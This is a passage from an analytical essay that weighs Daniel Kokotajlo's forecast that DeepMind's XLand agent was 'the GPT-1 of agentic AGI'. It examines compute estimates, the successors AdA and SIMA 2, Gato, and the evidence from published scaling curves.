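Before reading the paper, Kokotajlo called the announcement a somewhat big deal and said it was what he would have predicted. After reading it, he added that the paper's details supported its claims, and that this was "the GPT-1 of agent/goal-directed AGI" and the proof of concept. He uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean an AI that isn't limited to a narrow domain, even if it is much less able than a person. He expected an equivalent of GPT-3 after "two more papers" and a few more orders of magnitude of compute.

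In a later reply, he agreed that the agents didn't seem smart and that their strategies looked simple. But he could easily imagine them improving smoothly as developers made them bigger and trained them for longer in more varied environments.

The comparison makes more sense given how he classified earlier systems. He considered GPT-3 general but said it didn't pursue goals, while AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, pursued a goal but knew only one game. The XLand agent was general and pursued goals, though it did both badly, and he thought more scale would fix that. Another participant in the discussion thought GPT-2 was a closer match, because it too could attempt new tasks with little or no extra data, before anyone had shown how much more compute could improve that ability. The test results partly support both comparisons, since the agent improved greatly with fine-tuning, as GPT-1 did, but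 could also do a good deal without any, as GPT-2 could.

The term "GPT-3 equivalent" is the weakest part of the forecast, because Kokotajlo didn't say what such an agent would be able to do. For an agent, the equivalent of few-shot learning might be learning an unfamiliar game in a few attempts or working across many kinds of environment, and an agent could easily do the first but not the second.

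### OmegaStar

Kokotajlo had already asked, in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (March 2021), what researchers could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more compute. ("OOM" is short for order of magnitude.) He imagined that computers had suddenly become 10<sup>12</sup> times faster in 2016. DeepMind would then have spent 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP on some other project instead of 10<sup>23</sup> on AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. One of his candidates for that project was OmegaStar, a vastly scaled-up AlphaStar.

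The thought experiment holds methods fixed and changes only the scale. If OmegaStar would probably be transformative, meaning it would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, no new idea is strictly necessary, and the main uncertainty is how much of the extra compute is needed and when someone will be able to afford it. If it wouldn't be transformative, something besides compute is missing.

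XLand is relevant because AlphaStar learned only one game. Training it on StarCraft with a trillion times more compute might produce only an unbeatable StarCraft player. For OmegaStar to be general, a single network has to learn from reward across a great many environments, and XLand was evidence that this works, at least in a simple world.

One objection to the OmegaStar thought experiment is that it doesn't show how such a system would be transformative. A system that could win any video game would still need some way to do research, run a company or write software. Someone would have to build environments that teach those skills, or explain why skill at games would carry over. Kokotajlo fairly described his answers as "intuition pumps", but intuition pumps can't supply the missing explanation. They rely on readers finding it hard to believe that so much compute would fall short, and contain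 no further argument for readers who can believe it.

His forecast for XLand is far more modest, since it assumes scaling up by a few orders of magnitude rather than twelve and predicts only a counterpart to GPT-3. But it has a smaller version of the same problem. GPT-3's training text happened to include tasks that people care about, whereas XLand's goals concern only coloured shapes and floors. An agent could get steadily better at all of these goals without becoming useful for anything else.

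### How large was the agent?

The GPT-1 analogy also suggests that the XLand agent was small, took little compute to train, and could be scaled up much further. The paper doesn't say how much compute the training used, and Kokotajlo made his forecast without a figure for it. Two outside estimates came later.

Marius Hobbhahn estimated that the network had 3.5 million parameters. GPT-1 had about 30 times as many and GPT-3 about 50,000 times as many. A fruit fly has more synapses (connections between nerve cells) than this network has parameters.

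Anson Ho estimated the training compute from the hardware. DeepMind trained each agent on eight TPUv3s, which are Google processors for machine learning. Ho read the length of each generation off a chart: 15, 40, 25, 110 and 200 billion steps, for a total of 390 billion. At the reported speed of about 50,000 steps per second, that would take 90 days. The fine-tuning runs were slightly faster and imply 81 days. Ho settled on 85 days, or 7.3 million seconds, and multiplied:

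8 × (4.2 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 0.1 × 32 × (7.3 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 7.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP

| Factor | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Processors per agent | 8 | the paper |
| Peak speed of each, in FLOP per second | 4.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> | Ho's figure for the hardware |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 10% | a guess |
| Agents in the population | 32 | a guess based on an earlier DeepMind paper |
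| Training time in seconds | 7.3 million | the number of steps and the training speed |

The total depends most on the size of the population. The earlier paper used between 10 and 80 agents. The total would be about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP with 80 agents and about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> with eight, the number in one of the XLand ablations. Ho also suspected that 85 days was too long, because Stooke and colleagues describe generations as lasting days.

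A rough check suggests the estimate may be too high. If each step counts as a token, the rule of thumb behind GPT-3's compute figure gives about 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per agent. Ho's method gives 2.5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, about 300 times as much. Some of the difference is real, because an image network applies the same few parameters at thousands of positions in each picture, so it does far more arithmetic per parameter than a language model. The rest could be due to the guesses.

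If the estimate is roughly right, the agent was tiny, but its training used an enormous amount of compute, about a quarter as much as GPT-3's and nearly as much as AlphaStar's. These comparisons count the whole population of agents, because DeepMind needed the population to tune the task filter and to find its best agent. Training a single agent used less than a hundredth as much compute as GPT-3, but counting only that would overstate the similarity to GPT-1.

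GPT-1 was so cheap to train that its developers could scale it up a great deal before training cost millions of dollars. Starting from Ho's estimate, two more orders of magnitude would take an XLand agent to 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about 25 times the compute of GPT-3 and three times that of Google's later PaLM. Three orders of magnitude would take it to 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. "A few more orders of magnitude" was a reasonable description of the path from GPT-1, but for XLand it meant using more compute than any language model of the time, with no obvious product at the end.

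The XLand agent had 3.5 million parameters and 390 billion steps of experience. That is very lopsided by the standards of language models, where enlarging only the data brings diminishing returns. A bigger network might therefore have improved the agent for fairly little extra compute. This is worth testing, but the result is uncertain because the best balance between network size and experience may be different in reinforcement learning.

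### What never varied

The most substantial objection to Kokotajlo's enthusiasm came from a commenter who thought XLand was less varied than its numbers made it seem. Every world had the same physics, so physics added no novelty to the test tasks, and every goal used the same simple logical language. The commenter argued that the whole novelty of the work lay in handling new tasks without extra training, so it mattered how much of each test task was new and how much the agent had already met countless times.

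DeepMind's own description supports this. Stooke and colleagues deliberately kept the controls, the movement of players and the effects of gadgets constant throughout. The test games were new combinations of familiar predicates. Even hide and seek, which DeepMind kept out of training, was partly familiar, because agents had often trained with the goal of seeing another player. The new element was an opponent whose only goal was not to be seen.

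Kokotajlo didn't see why constant physics mattered, since humans and their ancestors also evolved under one set of physical laws. He also didn't think an AI would need to understand physics well to be dangerous.

The commenter replied that people have to learn much about the physical world that they don't inherit, such as what a Bronze Age blacksmith knew about metals. Such learning means performing well across many possible worlds, which an agent can't practise if all its worlds behave alike. The commenter seems to have the better argument here. The failure at the wide gap is a small example, since the agent had never trained in a world with inescapable places and walked into one.

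The two disagreed less about goals. Kokotajlo agreed that the result would be a bigger deal if the agents could handle first-order logic, which adds "every" and "some" to "and", "or" and "not". This would allow goals such as "every yellow object is near some purple object". XLand's predicates cover three yellow shapes and three purple ones, so each yellow shape has three possible partners, and listing every way to meet the goal takes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 options. The goals in DeepMind's tests had at most three options. An agent that understood "every" would need only the original sentence, and would know what to do when someone added a fourth yellow object.

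Kokotajlo offered to bet that if DeepMind retrained the agents with networks ten times larger, for ten times longer, in an environment whose goals could use first-order logic, they would do "decently well" on such goals. The commenter was tempted but thought the terms were hard to pin down, and pointed out that nobody could settle the bet unless DeepMind ran that exact experiment.

Settling the question would also have taken about a hundred times the compute, because the network would be ten times larger and trained for ten times longer. On Ho's estimate, that is again 25 times the compute used for GPT-3. Even if Kokotajlo had won, the objection would have remained, because his agents would have trained on first-order goals. Their success would show that a larger network can learn a richer goal language, but not that it can handle kinds of goals it wasn't trained on.

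The tasks that the agent failed would make a better test. DeepMind could train a larger agent the same way, again leaving out tasks with wide gaps, climbs that need several ramps, or co-players the agent must lead, and then see whether it earns any reward on those tasks. Both sides could agree on the result, and a success would be hard to attribute to practice.

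## XLand's successors: AdA (2023) and SIMA 2 (2025)

DeepMind followed the 2021 agent with two systems that bear on Kokotajlo's forecast. The Adaptive Agent (AdA) of 2023 also learned from reward in XLand, so it is the closest to a direct test. SIMA 2, from 2025, plays commercial video games and is built around one of Google's Gemini language models. It can do far more than AdA, but it is harder to count as evidence about XLand.

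### Learning a new world's rules in minutes

The commenter who argued with Kokotajlo had objected that physics in XLand never varied. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli et al., 2023) introduced XLand 2.0, which partly addresses this objection by giving each task its own production rules. When a rule's condition is met, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, those objects vanish and others may appear in their place. Gravity and movement still work the same way everywhere, but the effects of bringing two objects together differ from task to task, and the agent often can't see the rules. Goals became simpler, though. Each is now a single predicate or its negation, without "and" or "or", so the proposed bet on first-order logic is no closer to being settled.

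In one test task, the player must hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. A hidden rule produces the cube from the right pair of objects, and another destroys the ingredients if the player tries the wrong pair. The player can solve this on the first attempt only by luck. AdA therefore gets several attempts, called trials, of 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets after every trial, but the agent keeps its memory, and only the reward from the last trial counts towards its score.

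In training, AdA played each task up to six times in a row and learned from the reward across the whole series, so it could gain more reward later by using the early trials to find out how the world behaved. Its parameters don't change during a test, so it has to keep anything it discovers in its memory, much as GPT-3 picks up a task from examples in a prompt. The memory is a Transformer, the type of network behind the GPT models, which uses attention to look back over earlier observations. An older design of the same total size, which compresses the past into a fixed number of values, failed to adapt until the researchers added attention to it. Unlike the 2021 agent, AdA also receives its reward as an input.

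The single-player version of AdA had 353 million parameters, 169 million of them in the Transformer, and trained for 100 billion steps. As in 2021, training on randomly chosen tasks worked badly. The best selection method kept an archive of the 1,000 tasks on which the agent's predictions of its own reward were least accurate, and trained the agent only on those.

To compare AdA with humans, the researchers wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand and recruited 100 people, who first practised on 23 other tasks. Each person then played every test task with a set number of trials, from one to eight. The median score rose with the number of trials for both AdA and the people, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as the people did. "Human timescale" refers to this speed of improvement. The scores themselves are harder to compare because the people complained of lag.

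AdA had also practised in XLand for the equivalent of more than 400 years before the test. It still failed a task that people could solve, in which two objects had to be brought together but lifting or touching either one destroyed it. The solution was to push them with a third object, a situation that almost never occurs in XLand's generated tasks. People couldn't assemble eight objects on a high plateau without knocking any off the edge, but AdA could, at least when it could see the rules.

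### Four things to scale

Bauer and colleagues ran separate experiments on network size, memory, the number of training tasks and the complexity of those tasks. They tested each agent on 1,000 held-out tasks and divided its reward by the best reward that a version of AdA fine-tuned on those tasks could get. (The experiment on complexity used separate test sets.) They reported the median score and the 20th percentile, which is the score an agent reaches or beats on four tasks out of five, and so is the better guide to how widely its skill extends.

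| What varied | Range | Median | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer parameters | 6 million to 265 million | rose | rose more |
| Effective memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | rose | rose more |
| Pool of training tasks | 200 million to 25 billion | rose | rose more |
| Transformer parameters, varied landscapes | 6 million to 75 million | rose | rose |
| Transformer parameters, one empty room | 6 million to 57 million | fell after 42 million | fell after 42 million |

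To test the effect of network size, the researchers trained seven networks with 6 million to 265 million Transformer parameters for 75 billion steps each. Increasing the size helped most when the agent had many trials, so it improved learning during the test more than the first attempt. The paper describes the range of sizes as three orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 44, or about 1.6 orders of magnitude. Counting all parameters, the range is 41 million to 533 million, a factor of 13.

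The memory experiment varied how many recent steps the Transformer stored. An agent that stores 100 steps in each of six layers has an effective memory of 600 steps. It can, in principle, receive information from that far back because each layer passes on something about the steps before it. Storing 700 steps raises effective memory to 4,200. Five trials last at most 1,500 steps, yet scores on five trials kept rising as effective memory grew from 1,800 to 4,200. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the agent uses steps it can look up directly more easily than information relayed between layers. Effective memory therefore overstates how much history the agent can use well.

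Agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials. When the researchers raised the training maximum to 24 trials and the effective memory to 7,200 steps, agents kept improving for over half an hour. The same increase in memory without the extra trials brought no gain.

The smaller pool of training tasks combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, and the larger one combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. The researchers tried both pools with two network sizes, and the larger network gained more from the larger pool. But the larger pool's total of 25 billion tasks exaggerates the variety the agents saw. They trained for 25 billion steps and played each chosen task in 30 episodes of at least 75 steps, so none could have trained on more than about 11 million different tasks, a small fraction of even the smaller pool's 200 million. The larger pool probably helped because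 it had 12.5 times as many worlds and ten times as many games. Because the experiment tested only two pool sizes, it can't show how the benefit changes as the pool grows.

In the experiment on complexity, one set of agents trained in 4,000 varied landscapes and another in a single empty room. Both sets had the same number of games, and the researchers gave the room 5,000 starting arrangements of objects to keep the number of tasks similar. Performance in the varied landscapes kept rising with network size up to the largest network tested, but in the room it fell once the Transformer passed 42 million parameters. This suggests that a larger network is useful only if its environments are hard enough to need it, although the evidence for the fall comes from a single network of 57 million parameters. The two sets of agents had also learned from different teachers, and the researchers acknowledge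 that they can't separate the effect of the teachers from that of the environments.

### Why the straight lines are weak evidence

Bauer and colleagues plotted network size and memory length on unusual axes, with log(x) across and −log(1 − y) up, where x is the size or length and y is the score. The quantity 1 − y is the shortfall from a score of 1. On the vertical axis, going from 0 to 0.9 covers the same distance as going from 0.9 to 0.99, since each cuts the shortfall to a tenth. A straight line on these axes means that the shortfall follows a power law:

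1 − y = c × x<sup>−b</sup>

The points did look roughly straight, but so would many other curves over such a short range. As a made-up example, suppose a score rises from 0.50 to 0.72 as the network grows 44-fold. A power law that heads towards 1 can pass through both points, and so can a curve that levels off at 0.80. Halfway between the points on the horizontal axis, the first gives 0.63 and the second 0.65, a difference that would be easy to miss. For a network a thousand times larger still, they predict 0.90 and 0.79. A 44-fold range can therefore reveal little about a ceiling, and the memory experiment covered only a sevenfold range.

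The vertical axis is also a problem because a score of 1 represents the fine-tuned AdA's best result, not perfect play. An agent can exceed that score, which makes 1 − y negative, so it has no logarithm. Dividing by a stronger agent's rewards would have made every y smaller and produced a different curve from the same results. The researchers also didn't report fitting the smaller networks and predicting the largest, the test that Brown and colleagues' results provided for language-model loss.

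### Larger networks needed a teacher

For the first 4 billion steps, every network in the scaling experiments learned partly by imitating a teacher with 23 million Transformer parameters, as in the distillation method of 2021.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained agents without a teacher, and the one with 265 million Transformer parameters did much worse than the one with 23 million. With a teacher, the larger agent did clearly better. Someone who had only trained larger networks from scratch could have concluded that size was harmful. Distillation also helped when the student was no larger than its teacher and the two together had no more experience than an agent trained alone. Bauer and colleagues suspect that networks form poor internal representations early in reward training and that a fresh network with a teacher can avoid them. A second round of distillation helped less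 than the first.

The comparisons also gave each network the same number of steps, which favours large networks because each of their steps takes more compute. When each network was trained with 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, the best had 57 million Transformer parameters, and larger ones did worse. That much compute allowed 97 billion steps for the smallest network but only 5 billion for the largest, 4 billion of them with the teacher.

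Inefficient software may have accounted for part of the compute used. The largest network used about 27 billion FLOP per step to choose actions and only 4.4 billion to learn from them. When the researchers counted only the FLOP used for learning, larger networks still did better, though by less. The best size therefore depends on the software and the amount of compute available, and 57 million parameters isn't necessarily a limit of the method. Still, a forecaster who assumed that more parameters are always a good use of compute would have been wrong for this amount of compute.

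### SIMA 2 starts from a language model

Bauer and colleagues suggested, based on their scaling trends, that models like AdA might become the usual starting point for practical control problems. DeepMind's next general game-playing agent, SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), instead learned from recordings of people playing. Google DeepMind (2024) described it as a shift from individual games to one agent that follows instructions in many games. SIMA saw the screen and used a keyboard and mouse, but could follow only short, direct commands such as "Go to the campfire".

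In *SIMA 2*, Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) kept that interface and most of the games but rebuilt the agent around Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast Gemini model. They first trained the model to imitate recordings of human play, mixing in some of Gemini's ordinary training data to preserve its ability to reason and converse. They used a larger Gemini model to add written reasoning and dialogue to some of the recordings. Finally, they trained the agent with reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks for success. The finished agent writes its key presses and mouse movements as text, so the same network produces both language and actions. A user who asks it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato" can see it reason that this means the red house.

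Across the ten training environments, seven of them commercial games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players under the same time limits. Some limits were as short as three seconds, which hurt the humans' performance. SIMA 2 remained weaker at combat and gathering resources.

Games the agent had never played are a better test of the forecast. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points both in ASKA, a Viking survival game, and on a set of Minecraft tasks. In Minecraft, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 could only collect dirt and fight spiders. People new to these games succeeded on their first attempts at about 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks. The researchers counted only first attempts because a person learns the basics of a new game within two or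 three tasks. This comparison therefore leaves out AdA's main strength, which was improving over repeated attempts. SIMA 2 has only a short memory, which keeps it fast enough to play.

SIMA 2 needed both Gemini and gameplay recordings. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. SIMA 1, which had recordings but no language model, was much worse than SIMA 2 at unfamiliar games. Gameplay training also lowered the model's scores by about 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test. Bolton and colleagues call this a minor regression, but it seems larger than that.

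SIMA 2 can also practise without human demonstrations. In one experiment, Gemini scored SIMA 2's attempts at a fixed set of ASKA tasks from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the results. It passed less than a quarter of the tasks at first but eventually passed them all, with a higher average score than experienced players. Because Gemini provided both the training reward and the final scores, some of the gain could reflect learning what Gemini scores highly. More convincingly, an agent that chose its own practice tasks with Gemini's help later built a shelter in ASKA within an hour, which the original SIMA 2 couldn't do. Practice in generated city scenes also improved SIMA 2's scores in most of the natural landscapes it hadn't trained on.

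This is closer to what Kokotajlo had in mind than the rest of SIMA 2, since the agent improves by training on its own experience in more environments. But Bolton and colleagues don't report how the gains vary with model size or the number of games, so there is still no trend to extrapolate. They say that SIMA 2 struggles with long tasks that need many steps of reasoning, with precise control and with complex scenes. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result and noted that earlier attempts to train one system on several games hadn't succeeded.

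### Minecraft without a screen

A more recent DeepMind result moves further from XLand's method. Four agents running on the Gemini 4 Argon model finished Minecraft in 27 hours and 14 minutes by killing its final boss, the Ender Dragon. They wrote 2,783 short programs to control their characters, read the results as text, and died 605 times. CDN's *Cuatro agentes de IA Gemini se pasan Minecraft sin ayuda humana* dates the paper reporting this result to 15 October 2026.

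The result shows impressive planning, because the agents had to keep track of thousands of dependent steps for more than a day. It isn't comparable with SIMA 2's Minecraft scores. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, the software that ran the programs told the agents where blocks and creatures were and could plan routes for them, so they avoided the vision and fine-control problems that limit SIMA 2. The paper also documents only one run, on easy difficulty. Argon is a general-purpose model that plays by writing code, so its success has little to do with the idea of training an agent by reward in thousands of small worlds.

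### How the 2021 forecast did

AdA supports Kokotajlo on two of the three things he expected to scale, network size (with the conditions above) and variety. It had 100 times as many parameters as the 2021 agent. AdA didn't test longer training, because it trained for 100 billion steps, compared with 200 billion for the last generation of the 2021 agent.

AdA also didn't use the "few more orders of magnitude" of compute. Ho estimates that training one 2021 agent took 680 processor-days and training the whole population took nearly 22,000. AdA and its teacher trained for five weeks on 64 processors of the same kind, or about 2,240 processor-days. That is about three times as much as one 2021 agent but only about a tenth as much as the population, which AdA didn't need. Ho's figures are rough, but even large errors wouldn't make this a hundredfold increase. Much of the progress must have come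 from design changes such as repeated trials, the Transformer memory and hidden rules. No published score compares the two agents on the same tasks, so we can't tell whether the gain was smooth.

AdA arrived within two years, and it counts as a counterpart to GPT-3 if such an agent only has to learn new tasks from a few attempts. It could also learn from a demonstration, as GPT-3 does from solved examples. When another agent controlled AdA's character for the first trial, AdA did better in later trials than it did without this help, though not as well as the demonstrator. But AdA could do nothing outside XLand, so it doesn't meet the forecast if a counterpart must also work across many kinds of task.

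SIMA 2 has much more of this breadth, and someone asking only whether general game-playing agents improved after 2021 can fairly count it as a success for Kokotajlo. But it is poor evidence for his inference from XLand, because it gets its knowledge from a language model and most of its skill from human players. The change of method doesn't refute the inference either, since DeepMind's papers don't show whether the earlier method was abandoned because it had stopped improving or because a cheaper one had come along.

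## Gato (2022): one imitation-trained model for hundreds of tasks

In May 2022, between the first XLand agent and AdA, DeepMind announced Gato, a general agent that learned by imitation instead of reward. Gato is a single network that plays Atari games, moves simulated robots, stacks blocks with a real robot arm, captions images and holds simple conversations. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes a training process much like GPT-3's. The network learned to predict the next token, but many of the tokens stood for button presses and joint movements.

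### One sequence for everything

A Transformer reads a sequence of tokens, so the researchers had to convert every kind of data into that form.

| Data | Conversion |
|---|---|
| Text | words and fragments of words, coded from 0 to 31,999 |
| Images | squares of 16 by 16 pixels, read in order like words on a page |
| Button presses and other discrete values | whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 |
| Joint angles, torques and other continuous values | scaled to between −1 and 1, sorted into 1,024 equal bins, and coded from 32,000 to 33,023 |

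A torque of 0.25, for example, falls in bin 640 and becomes token 32,640. A recorded game turns into a long line of tokens for what the player observed, a separator, tokens for what the player did, and then the same again for the next step. The network trains on stretches of 1,024 tokens, with this loss:

L = −Σ m<sub>l</sub> log p(s<sub>l</sub> | s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>l−1</sub>)

Here s<sub>l</sub> is the token at position l. The factor m<sub>l</sub> is 1 if that token is text or an action, and 0 if it is part of an image or another observation. Gato therefore learns to predict an expert's next action, but not the observations that follow it.

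To play a game, Gato first receives part of a successful demonstration, which identifies the task. It then receives the current observation and produces action tokens one at a time. Software converts these tokens into a button press or a movement, and the game returns a new observation.

Reed and colleagues count 604 tasks, apparently 596 control tasks plus eight collections of text and images. Control data made up 85% of the training mix. It consisted of 63 million recorded episodes, or about 1.5 trillion tokens, mostly from specialist agents that had already been trained separately with rewards. The researchers found it best to keep only episodes with at least 80% of the reward that the specialist could sustain.

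### Scores against the experts

The researchers ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task and scored it on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the specialist's score. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks, or about three quarters of them. On the 45 tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it scored above 50% on 44, above 80% on 35 and above 90% on only three. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games.

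Gato had trained on all these tasks, so the scores show how much one network can learn but provide little evidence about its performance on new tasks. In a test that went slightly beyond the training data, Gato used the real robot arm to stack blocks whose shapes were missing from that data. It succeeded 50% of the time, about the same as an imitation agent built only for stacking (49%).

### Three sizes and a curve

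Reed and colleagues also trained smaller versions, with 79 million and 364 million parameters, to compare with the full 1.18-billion-parameter model. They averaged each model's scores within each group of environments and then across groups. After the same number of training tokens, larger models scored higher.

That is three points over a 15-fold range of sizes, too few to rule out a ceiling like the one in the made-up sigmoid earlier. A ceiling is likely here because the measure is a percentage of an expert's score. One reader estimated from the graph that each step up in size raised the score by about a fifth. From a hypothetical 60%, three more such steps would give 72%, 86% and 104%, so the trend could soon continue only if models outperformed the experts they imitate. The score also depends on how the tasks are averaged, which gives the puzzle game Sokoban as much weight as 254 tasks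 in the 3D environment DM Lab combined.

There was plenty of room to build something bigger. The Decoder called Gato tiny beside language models such as Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and PaLM, with 540 billion. DeepMind had kept it small so that it could control the robot arm in real time. Training used a million batches of 512 sequences, or about 524 billion tokens, so the rule of thumb used for GPT-3 gives

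6 × (1.18 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (5.24 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 3.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

This is about 1/85 of GPT-3's compute. It leaves out whatever the specialists cost to train.

### "All about scale"

Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's senior authors, drew the boldest conclusion. Replying on Twitter to a sceptical article, he wrote of the search for AGI, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The full thread, which The Next Web reprinted, is more modest. Besides bigger models, he listed smarter memory, faster sampling, more modalities and "innovative data" among the things that remained, and he said that these problems needed research. This makes his forecast hard to test, because if a larger Gato had disappointed, he could have blamed its memory or its data.

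De Freitas gave no figure for how much larger a Gato would have to be. In an online discussion of the paper, one forecaster thought that even 100 times Gato's scale would probably fall short of AGI. Their rough median was 1,000 times, with the model, the amount of data and its variety all growing together. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by 1,000 multiplies compute by a million, to about 3.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, or nearly 12,000 times what GPT-3 used. Another participant was 95% confident that nobody would build a Gato even 100 times larger, because the training data would be too hard to produce. They expected DeepMind to find another way of getting data.

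DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said that a larger version of Gato was under way, which prompted further forecasts in the forum discussion *What will the scaled up GATO look like?* A participant who appears to be Kokotajlo gave a 75% chance that the next version would have 5 to 50 billion parameters. Another gave an 80% chance of 50 to 200 billion if it appeared within four months, and expected about a trillion within two years. Both thought it would probably still play unfamiliar Atari games worse than people.

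### New tasks needed new training

The Next Web's reporter compared Gato to a console that stores 600 games, rather than one game that people can play in 600 ways. The comparison is fair if learning one task did not help Gato with the others, and Reed and colleagues tested this on four tasks left out of training.

The researchers had hoped that Gato could learn a new task from a demonstration in its prompt, as GPT-3 does from solved examples. But one image can take more than a hundred tokens, so for some tasks Gato's 1,024-token context window covers only a few moments of play. In early trials, prompting gave no significant benefit in new environments. They instead fine-tuned the 364-million-parameter version on a limited number of demonstrations of each task and compared it with versions trained on less varied data.

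| Held-out task | Effect of earlier training |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | all data worked best; text and images alone didn't help |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | all data worked best; text and images alone did harm |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | data from the same 3D environment was enough to come close to the maximum |
| Atari boxing | an untrained network did better than any of the trained ones |

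Related experience helped, while unrelated experience did little or even hurt performance. This weakens the case that training on more kinds of data will produce a more general agent, because that would require distant tasks to help each other. But four tasks are a small sample, and only one of them was an Atari game.

Defenders replied that it was too early to expect much transfer from such a small model, and that GPT-1 had also needed fine-tuning. An experiment on simulated block-stacking gives them some support. Larger versions of Gato generally adapted to new shapes from fewer demonstrations, although the middle-sized one did badly with a single demonstration. On the real robot arm, the researchers fine-tuned the full-size Gato to stack blue on green, when it had previously seen only red on blue. With 500 human demonstrations, recorded in under three hours, and some simulated ones, it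 succeeded 60% of the time. An agent trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. So Gato's earlier training could help a lot with a closely related task, even if it didn't produce an agent that could learn any task.

Henney (2022), in *Scaling False Peaks*, objected more broadly that every approach scales only up to a point, after which a different one is needed. He argued that a small business can run on spreadsheets, but Amazon can't run on bigger spreadsheets. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't help a forecaster estimate where that point is for Gato.

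### Teachers as a limit and a cost

Training an agent to copy experts doesn't directly reward it for outperforming them. Gato's supporters argued that imitators can still surpass their teachers by avoiding occasional mistakes or by combining the strengths of several teachers. Gato did beat the expert at stacking after fine-tuning on 100 to 1,000 demonstrations. But the comparison favoured Gato, which had by then trained on the test shapes, while the expert apparently hadn't.

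An Atari experiment suggests that the quality of the recordings a model imitates matters a great deal. Reed and colleagues trained a network of Gato's size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human at 44 of 51 games. In the other seven, the experts that supplied the recordings were below the human average. Gato beat the average human at 23 games, and the researchers took the gap as a sign that a bigger Gato would improve. They may be right, but Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training, so the specialist network's advantage could also come from more training on Atari.

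Someone also has to produce the demonstrations. Anyone who wants a Gato for 600 games must first have 600 good players, and could use those directly or fine-tune whichever is closest to a new task. Reed and colleagues conceded that no web-scale dataset existed for control. They pointed to recordings of online games and self-driving cars, and to video sites, where people do things on camera but nobody logs their actions. They also argued that a good specialist, once trained, can generate unlimited high-quality data. Defenders added that demonstrations can come from people, or from search programs too slow to use in practice. The data therefore needn't always come from reward-trained agents, but someone still has to record or generate it, whereas most of GPT-3's training text was already on the web.

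### Imitation follows predictable curves, up to a ceiling

Later work put the study of imitation on a firmer footing than Gato's three points. Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, trained networks of many sizes to copy an expert at eight Atari games and at NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels for every attempt. The NetHack expert was AutoAscend, a program that follows hand-written rules. As compute grew, loss fell along a power law towards a floor, and the score rose smoothly:

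R = 1 / (a × C<sup>γ</sup> + b)

C is compute, and γ is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows and R approaches 1/b. In Atari, that limit was exactly the expert's average score. This supports the objection that an agent trained by imitation can't outperform its demonstrations, although each network imitated only one expert and so couldn't combine the strengths of several.

Tuyls and colleagues also ran the test that Gato's developers didn't report. They fitted curves to NetHack agents trained with up to 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, predicted how larger training runs would turn out, and then did those runs. The predicted loss was almost exactly right, and the scores were slightly better than predicted. By the usual rule of thumb, the loss forecast extended about seven times beyond the fitted range, while the score forecasts extended only 1.5 and three times beyond it. The method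 worked, but for much smaller extrapolations than scaling Gato up a thousandfold would require.

The best agent scored 7,784 in NetHack's monk role, compared with 4,504 for the best earlier agent trained only on recordings and 17,274 for AutoAscend, the program whose recorded games it learned from. More compute alone probably wouldn't close the gap, because the fitted curve levels off well below AutoAscend's score. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that this is partly because AutoAscend keeps track of more of the game's past than the network has access to. AutoAscend is also a poor player by human standards, so even a perfect copy of it would play poorly.

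Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, trained agents to imitate human players, using 8.6 years of recordings from the team combat game *Bleeding Edge*. Imitation loss again followed power laws, but the best model size for a given amount of compute, C, depended on how the network received images. When each image became 540 tokens, a design similar to Gato's, the optimal number of parameters grew as C<sup>0.32</sup>. When each image became a single vector, it grew as C<sup>0.66</sup> by the researchers' preferred method of fitting, and as C<sup>0.47</sup> by the method they had to use for the tokenised design. With ten times the compute, the optimal model would be about 2.1, 4.6 or 3 times as large, respectively. A forecast of how many parameters a successor to Gato will have is therefore little help in predicting how good it will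 be, unless the forecast also gives the design and the amount of data.

Pearce and colleagues measured loss rather than how well the agents played. To justify this, they reanalysed the results of Tuyls and colleagues and found that lower loss closely tracked higher scores, with correlations stronger than −0.94. But both studies trained each network on a single game, so they support only the idea that imitation improves smoothly with scale. The idea that training on hundreds of different tasks will produce general ability still rests on Gato's own mixed results.

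### No larger Gato, and a claim about robots

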